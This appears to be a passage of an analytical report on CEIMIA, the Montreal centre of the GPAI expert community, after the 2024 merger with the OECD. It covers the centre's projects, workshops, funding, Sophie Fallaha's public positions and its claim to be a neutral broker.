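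The centre kept its access to the OECD's wider network. In October 2024 Madeleine Chenette, then Canada's ambassador to the OECD, invited the centre to present how the three centres worked at a two-day meeting held by Business at OECD, which represents business at the organisation.

### Members and experts since the merger

GPAI had 44 member countries at the merger, made up of the OECD's 38 members and six others. The European Union also takes part, so *GPAI東京専門家支援センターの活動について* (2024), by NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts the Tokyo centre, gives a total of 45. CEIMIA's annual report counts 44 countries "including" the European Union, which is one too few.

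Malta and Saudi Arabia joined the partnership in February 2026, according to the OECD, bringing the total to 46 countries and the European Union. New members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, show that they actively promote responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate suitable experts. Existing members must also agree unanimously to admit them. Saudi Arabia is a surprising addition because it is an absolute monarchy and the partnership's founders stressed democratic values.

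The number of experts is less clear, because CEIMIA and the OECD each publish two figures. CEIMIA's annual report for 2024–25 and the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* both give more than 500, but the two organisations' pages about the centres give more than 240.

The figure of 500 clearly covers the whole merged community. The figure of 240 may cover only experts who work with the centres, but it seems more likely to be an early count from before the two groups of experts had fully combined, because both pages give it alongside the old total of 44 countries. GPAI had about 150 experts of its own in March 2024, so the merger seems to have enlarged the pool of experts even by the lower count.

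### The Network of Centres

Japan proposed the third centre, and GPAI's ministers approved it on 13 December 2023. About six weeks earlier, G7 leaders had welcomed the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They had also called for more joint projects with GPAI. Japan wanted the centre to support research on putting those principles into practice and to gather evidence for policy on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

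The Tokyo centre opened on 1 July 2024, the day the merger took effect. Its first secretary general was Yuko Harayama, a former deputy director for science, technology and industry at the OECD, according to NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024). On 3 July, in New Delhi, Harayama asked the Paris and Montreal centres to cooperate.

CEIMIA, Inria and NICT also signed a memorandum of understanding, which CEIMIA describes as a result of their workshop in Paris in May 2024. CEIMIA does not give the date of signature or the terms. The three work together as the Network of Centres but remain independent, with separate funding. CEIMIA's *Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI* lists the centres' leaders as Harayama in Tokyo, Sophie Fallaha in Montreal and Aurélie Simard in Paris.

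The Network organises its projects as a four-stage cycle:

1. At the Innovation Workshop, officials and experts turn a problem into a project proposal.
2. In the laboratory, researchers explore the idea and run experiments.
3. In the incubator, governments and other sponsors help to develop, test and introduce a usable product.
4. Through the academy, the centres share what they have learned in courses and other teaching materials.

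These are four types of activity, not separate institutions. In June 2024, the concept note still described the laboratory, incubator and academy as proposals. They add structure to a process that CEIMIA already followed in part before the merger, when it mentored AI teams and tested guides with governments.

### From workshop to work plan

The Tokyo workshop of May 2025 is the best example of how the Network chooses new projects. The centres first surveyed experts and other interested people, then settled on four themes. Over two days, 12 groups discussed the themes, combined their ideas and presented joint results. The centres reported these results to the GPAI Plenary in June.

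ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025) describes five proposals:

- "living labs" that would collect and share good practice in using AI, especially in poorer countries
- a detailed map of how the various AI governance frameworks overlap and conflict
- common technical standards and contract terms for sharing data across borders
- a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages and test whether AI systems respect different cultures
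- a review of the tools for governing open-source AI, followed by work to fill the gaps

Two of the five became projects in the centres' 2026 work plan. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists a project on multilingual and multicultural AI and another on living labs, which will take the form of an online platform. The plan has nine associated projects, and several of those the OECD describes began before the Tokyo workshop. The workshop therefore adds to a continuing programme rather than producing a new one each year.

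The Network and its predecessors have held four editions.

| Edition | Participants | Countries | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 2023 | – | – | – |
| Paris, May 2024 | About 120 | 24 | AI safety, wider access to AI, sustainable agriculture |
| Tokyo, 28–29 May 2025 | Over 170, of whom 137 attended in person | 41 | AI in poorer countries, governance frameworks, languages and cultures, open-source AI |
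| Rio de Janeiro, 19–20 May 2026 | 75 | Over 15 | AI literacy, international cooperation, local knowledge, cultural diversity |

CEIMIA ran the Paris edition with Inria. The participants included 59 government representatives and 30 GPAI experts, who produced ten project ideas with plans for carrying them out. CEIMIA counts 14 GPAI members among the 24 countries, but its list includes Chile, which joined only through the merger.

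Tokyo was the largest edition, with over 170 participants according to both the OECD and the Japanese organisers. Government agencies supplied 44% of the participants, and 41% of all participants came from Asia.

Rio was much smaller than Tokyo, even counting only Tokyo's in-person attendees. The total of 75 comes from CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). *Rio de Janeiro Hosted the GPAI Innovation Workshop 2026* (2026), by the Brazilian hosts, IIA-LNCC, reports about 60 international experts and 27 Brazilians, or about 87 people if these are separate groups. But the hosts had already given the figure of 60 before the event, so CEIMIA's count is probably more reliable.

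CEIMIA and its hosts also describe their roles differently. CEIMIA calls itself the lead organiser, working at the invitation of Brazil's science ministry and alongside the Paris and Tokyo centres, while IIA-LNCC lists itself as the organiser and the three centres as co-organisers. CEIMIA probably led for the Network while the Brazilians handled the event locally. Brazilian organisations also helped pay for the event, including the country's internet steering committee, which approved R$80,000 in sponsorship (CGI.br, 2026).

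## Work, funding and Sophie Fallaha's public positions since the merger

Since July 2024 CEIMIA has mostly produced resources for other organisations, such as checklists, policy guides, comparisons of laws and a database. Several of these projects began before the merger, and partners or contractors did much of the work. The clearest example is a roadmap for governments deciding whether to share their data with AI developers.

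### The roadmap for sharing government data

Governments hold data that nobody else can easily collect, including health records, census returns, court decisions and official registers. GPAI describes such data as authoritative and often close to comprehensive, which makes it valuable for AI. Much of it concerns people who had little choice about providing it.

GPAI's experts began by studying how governments already shared data with companies. The OECD's *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* covers contracts, open data, data stewardships and public-private partnerships, with four case studies. In November 2024 the experts published the roadmap, which turns this research into a procedure. In outline, officials do three things:

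1. They assess whether there is a good opportunity to share the data.
2. They choose a suitable mechanism for sharing it.
3. They set up a governance structure to oversee the arrangement.

The roadmap divides the decision to share data into stages and each stage into several "dimensions", which officials work through with a checklist. According to CEIMIA's *The role of governments as a provider of data for artificial intelligence*, a government should be able to answer yes on every dimension before it shares anything.

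Suppose a health ministry wants to give a company hospital records to train a diagnostic model. The experts' earlier research suggests it would need a legal basis for disclosing the records, a limit on what the company may use them for, and a way to disclose no more than that use requires. A ministry with a good purpose but no legal basis would have to wait. But CEIMIA also allows governments to follow only part of the checklist, which weakens the rule because an official could skip the question most likely to be answered "no".

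The three authorities that piloted the roadmap, in Nigeria's Jigawa State, Turkey and Uruguay, differ in wealth and AI adoption. The pilots were therefore a reasonable test of whether officials in different places could follow the roadmap, but did not test whether it leads to better decisions. CEIMIA gives no example of a dataset that any of the three released or withheld because of it.

Outside contractors wrote the roadmap under three GPAI experts. Five of the eight authors worked at the consultancy Oxford Insights, according to the French edition by Rogerson, Rahim and colleagues (2025). The experts' working group cleared the roadmap for publication. According to a disclaimer on the OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* page, GPAI and OECD members did not approve reports planned before the merger. The roadmap is therefore expert advice that no government has to follow.

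### Comparing and aligning AI rules

A company that sells an AI system in several countries has to meet several sets of rules. In its interoperability project, CEIMIA looks for ways to make those rules, and the technical standards behind them, work together. The centre launched a report and policy guide, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, on 25 November 2025, with support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm.

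Le Peuch (2026) reports in *CEIMIA in Action* that the researchers analysed the gaps in current AI governance and then examined four attempts at interoperability in other, unnamed sectors. They used the lessons to write separate roadmaps for governments, companies, standards bodies and non-profits. Some of the four attempts had failed, and including them was a good choice because a study of successes alone cannot show what goes wrong.

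The project's aim is more questionable. Le Peuch writes that this phase set out to analyse how interoperability "presents an optimal path forward", which assumes much of the answer. A country may have good reasons for rules that fit badly with its neighbours', such as wanting stricter protection for its citizens. Participants at the launch workshop did discuss AI sovereignty, alongside trade and regulatory governance. Sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on, can easily conflict with interoperability.

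CEIMIA also publishes a series comparing AI policy across jurisdictions. On 9 October 2025, the centre presented what was then the latest report, on intellectual property, at a summit in the United States. Francesca Mazzi, an affiliate researcher at CEIMIA, led a discussion there with ten experts on how different jurisdictions apply copyright to AI. Such a comparison is useful to a ministry drafting rules or a start-up choosing where to operate.

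### Weave and other projects

CEIMIA and the Centre for AI and Climate developed Weave, an open platform for electricity data, with British government money. Researchers need to know when and where people use electricity to plan local networks and reduce reliance on fossil fuels. British network operators collect this information from smart meters, but it has been hard to find and use. Weave puts it in one place in a usable form.

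By 2025 the platform held more than two billion rows of data from over two million British homes, which CEIMIA calls the largest open smart-meter dataset in the world. People in more than 40 countries had downloaded its data, and teams had used it at hackathons at Columbia University and the British prime minister's office. This use is better evidence of demand than exists for most CEIMIA projects, but it does not show how much carbon anyone has saved.

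The centre also worked with Mila to produce a report and policy guide on gender equality and diversity in AI. More than 200 people from over 50 countries contributed, and the report contains 14 main recommendations. A separate project deals with "discoverability", or how easily people come across French-language culture online. Its researchers developed a mathematical measure of discoverability for streaming services' recommendation systems, so that engineers and social scientists could use the same definition.

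### The Africa strategy

CEIMIA published a five-year strategy for Africa on 12 September 2024. It has four workstreams:

- mentoring AI teams as they expand their projects responsibly
- helping African Union member states draw up national AI strategies
- training local experts and communities in responsible AI
- carrying out applied research in new areas of AI

The mentoring drew on CEIMIA's existing West African programme with IDRC, the Canadian research funder. The training workstream includes a planned laboratory for responsible AI at the University of Yaoundé II in Cameroon. IDRC supported a feasibility study, and the partners arranged a three-day workshop in April 2025 to discuss the laboratory with experts from Cameroon, other African countries and Canada.

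In her message in the 2024–25 annual report, Sophie Fallaha listed the "launch" of the laboratory among the year's achievements. The body of the report describes a feasibility study and a "future" laboratory, so the laboratory was still being planned.

Supporting national strategies across a continent is an ambitious goal for an organisation with about ten staff. The strategy had been downloaded nearly 300 times by the time of the report. More encouragingly, 107 researchers from ten low- and middle-income countries worked on CEIMIA projects in 2024–25, close to half of the 229 who had taken part since 2021.

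### Elections and deepfakes

CEIMIA's most visible work in Quebec has been with IVADO, an AI research and training consortium led by the Université de Montréal. In January 2025 IVADO and CEIMIA (2025) published a report on three threats to democracy: microtargeting (aiming political messages at narrow groups of voters), deepfakes and false information. That October they released a voluntary code of conduct for Quebec's political parties.

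University professors Catherine Régis, Christian Gagné and Marc-Antoine Dilhac wrote the code. Parties that sign it promise to label AI-generated content, avoid misinformation and deepfakes, protect personal data, secure their AI systems and train their staff. Fallaha and the three professors argued for it in an open letter in the newspaper *La Presse* on 27 October 2025. IVADO's *Proposed code of conduct for the use of AI* lists the letter.

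Two parties endorsed the principles at the launch. CEIMIA's *AI and Elections* (2026) records that on 24 March 2026 the National Assembly voted unanimously for a motion urging all the parties represented there to sign "without delay". Four parties had signed by 24 August, six weeks before the provincial election. The Conservatives were not among them, although IVADO (2025) had named their leadership among those invited to refine the text.

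The four parties seemed to disagree about what they had signed. In statements published by CEIMIA (2026), the director of the Coalition Avenir Québec said the party had committed not to use AI during the campaign, and a spokesperson for Québec solidaire said all parties had agreed not to use it for electoral purposes. The code contains no such ban, and the Liberal leader, Charles Milliard, described it more accurately as a commitment to use AI transparently, responsibly and securely.

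*L'IA et les élections* (2026), an article on the Quebec news site Pieuvre, reports that AI-generated content did not have the effect on the election that people might have feared. This is weak evidence that the code worked, because parties are only one source of misleading content and the threat may have been smaller than expected.

### What Fallaha argues

In public, Fallaha mainly argues that governments need practical tools because technology often moves faster than policy and regulation. In the 2024–25 message, she called CEIMIA's products an "AI governance toolbox" and wrote that reconciling the speed of technology with that of policy and regulation had been difficult from the first day.

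A good argument for this position is that a ministry can adopt a checklist in weeks, while a law may take years and be out of date by the time it passes. But checklists are voluntary, and the organisations most likely to adopt one are probably those that were already careful. The position also suits Fallaha, who heads a centre that makes such tools.

Fallaha does not appear to regard them as a substitute for law. At a business event in December 2025, according to Le Peuch, she described the risks that unregulated AI use poses to companies, to society and globally. In July 2025, CEIMIA and the Canadian government held an online G7 workshop where smaller businesses, AI specialists and standards bodies discussed a toolkit for applying the principles of the Hiroshima AI Process.

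On elections, Fallaha has called for media literacy as well as responsible technical solutions. She did so at the World Summit AI in Amsterdam in 2024, where she spoke about the growing threat of deepfakes and disinformation. When the four Quebec parties signed the code, she said that voters' free choice depends above all on reliable and verifiable information.

Fallaha's most frequent theme is trust. *CEIMIA in Action* (Séguin, 2025) reports that her talk at the Upper Bound conference in Alberta in May 2025 was about how governance and public trust shape Canadian AI. A year later she said that Canada could adopt AI successfully only if people had confidence in its safety and the literacy to use it. This is plausible as a claim about adoption, but raising public confidence is a worthwhile policy goal only if the systems are actually safe. Literacy helps because people who understand a system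 can better judge when to distrust it.

Fallaha has said less in her own words about lower-income countries. Her message presents the Yaoundé laboratory and the diversity report as examples of CEIMIA's values in practice. Elsewhere in the annual report, the centre says it is convinced that these countries must take part in discussions about how AI develops.

None of these talks or messages contains a position on the risks of highly advanced AI, such as people losing control of it. CEIMIA has attended events where such risks were a main subject, including AI Safety Connect in February 2025. Fallaha often uses the word "safety", mostly together with trust and adoption, and the dangers she describes in detail are deepfakes and disinformation. This does not show that she dismisses the larger risks.

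### Advisory roles

CEIMIA says it has contributed to nine local or national committees and seven international ones since it was founded. They include the Canadian government's advisory council on AI and, since 2024–25, an AI advisory committee at the federal procurement department. The centre also works with the standards bodies ISO and IEEE.

CEIMIA's best-known international role was advising the United Nations Secretary-General's high-level advisory body on AI. CEIMIA writes that it was invited to join the body, but this was as part of a wider network of advisers, not as a member. It commented on the body's interim report, contributed to expert briefings and took part in risk assessment exercises.

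Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, invited Fallaha to a lunch on AI with President Emmanuel Macron that brought together 12 leaders in the field. She and Canada's ambassador to the OECD opened the 2024 ALL IN, a large Canadian AI conference that CEIMIA co-founded.

### Money after the founding grants

Ottawa's five-year founding commitment would have run out in 2025 or 2026, depending on whether it began in 2020 or 2021. It is unclear whether Canada and Quebec renewed their grants. CEIMIA was still publishing new work in November 2026, so it had some funding, but its annual report and later releases include no figure for core funding.

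CEIMIA's priority for 2025–26 was "resilience", which meant strengthening the Network of Centres and finding more varied sources of revenue. The centre attributed this priority to the complexity of international politics and its effect on the centre's work. The plan also fits an organisation whose first grants were ending. The two explanations may both be true, since a centre that depends on foreign governments for project money is exposed when their priorities change.

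Most of CEIMIA's project funding comes from governments, though the centre already describes it as diversified. Britain, Singapore and IDRC provided about 86% of the contributions CEIMIA listed in March 2025. Philanthropic donations made up C$475,000, or about 5%. Project money also tends to have a fixed purpose and an end date, so it is a poor replacement for a grant that pays salaries and rent.

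Canada's "AI for All" strategy, announced on 4 June 2026, has six pillars, including one on international partnerships and alliances, which is close to CEIMIA's work. The same day, CEIMIA (2026) welcomed the strategy's emphasis on trust and literacy and said it was ready to help the government carry out the plan. Its response mentions no grant, contract or formal role for the centre, so it is best read as an offer of services and not as evidence of funding, though the strategy may bring CEIMIA work later.

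### The claim to be a neutral broker

CEIMIA twice called itself a "neutral broker" in that response. The claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the federal government helped found the centre, and the release praised a federal policy and offered to help carry it out.

CEIMIA is not neutral between countries. Promoting Canadian and Quebec AI is one of its formal objectives, and the two governments appointed two of the directors on its first elected board. It went to the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as part of a Canadian delegation. In its annual report, CEIMIA describes itself at the summit as a "Canadian voice" and says that taking part brought it closer to Canada's international position on responsible AI.

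The Google.org money raises a different problem, because Google sells AI in many countries and would probably save money if their rules fitted together better. Google.org, its philanthropic arm, helped pay for a project that set out to explain why such alignment was the best way forward. There is no evidence that Google.org influenced the findings, and CEIMIA discloses the support. But readers of the report have reason to want to know what say Google.org had, and CEIMIA does not explain this in its published accounts of the project.

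The case for the claim is based on how the centre works with people who disagree. Four rival parties endorsed the Quebec code, which they are unlikely to have done if they thought it favoured an opponent. The centre's projects have several government funders. Outside experts led the data project, and governments on three continents tested the work. The centre's members come from business, universities, government and civil society. By CEIMIA's own measure, 54% of its projects in 2024–25 had a balanced mix of these groups, compared with 44% for the whole period since 2021.

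The documented safeguards are modest. Auditors gave the accounts for the year to March 2025 a clean opinion, which shows that the centre reported its finances fairly but does not measure funders' influence. The mixed board helps, although some of its members have come from technology companies. The annual report sets out no conflict-of-interest rules for projects and no limits on what funders may review or change. CEIMIA may have such rules internally, and publishing them would strengthen its claim to be a "neutral broker". For now, "experienced convener" would be a more accurate description.

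### The procurement guide of November 2026

The centre's latest major publication, dated 18 November 2026, is a guide to the environmental side of buying AI, which it produced with IVADO and Future Earth Canada. AI uses energy, water and minerals and creates electronic waste, and public bodies are large enough customers to influence what suppliers offer. The guide contains 48 practices in six steps, which IVADO (2026) lists as follows:

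1. Ask whether the task needs AI at all.
2. Settle who will oversee the system and under what rules.
3. Work out in advance what effects it may have.
4. Write down what suppliers must provide.
5. Teach staff the rules for using the system.
6. Track how well it performs and publish the results.

The first step may be the most valuable, because a buyer who finds that it does not need AI avoids the whole environmental footprint. A matrix ranks the practices by how easy they are and how much harm they could prevent, so an organisation can begin with the easy and effective ones. Fallaha said that a buyer could choose a high-performing system and still keep its footprint small.

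CIRAIG, the life cycle research centre that Fallaha ran before she joined CEIMIA, led the research and drafting. The Quebec government, whose buyers are among the intended readers, commented on the text and sat on the expert advisory committee.

The partners scheduled a free webinar on the guide for 27 November. *Webinaire* (2026), the invitation from ECPAR, a Quebec forum on responsible procurement, announced a talk by the firm Cima+ on how it applies several of the recommendations. At least one named firm therefore follows some of the guide's advice, although it may have adopted the practices before the guide came out.
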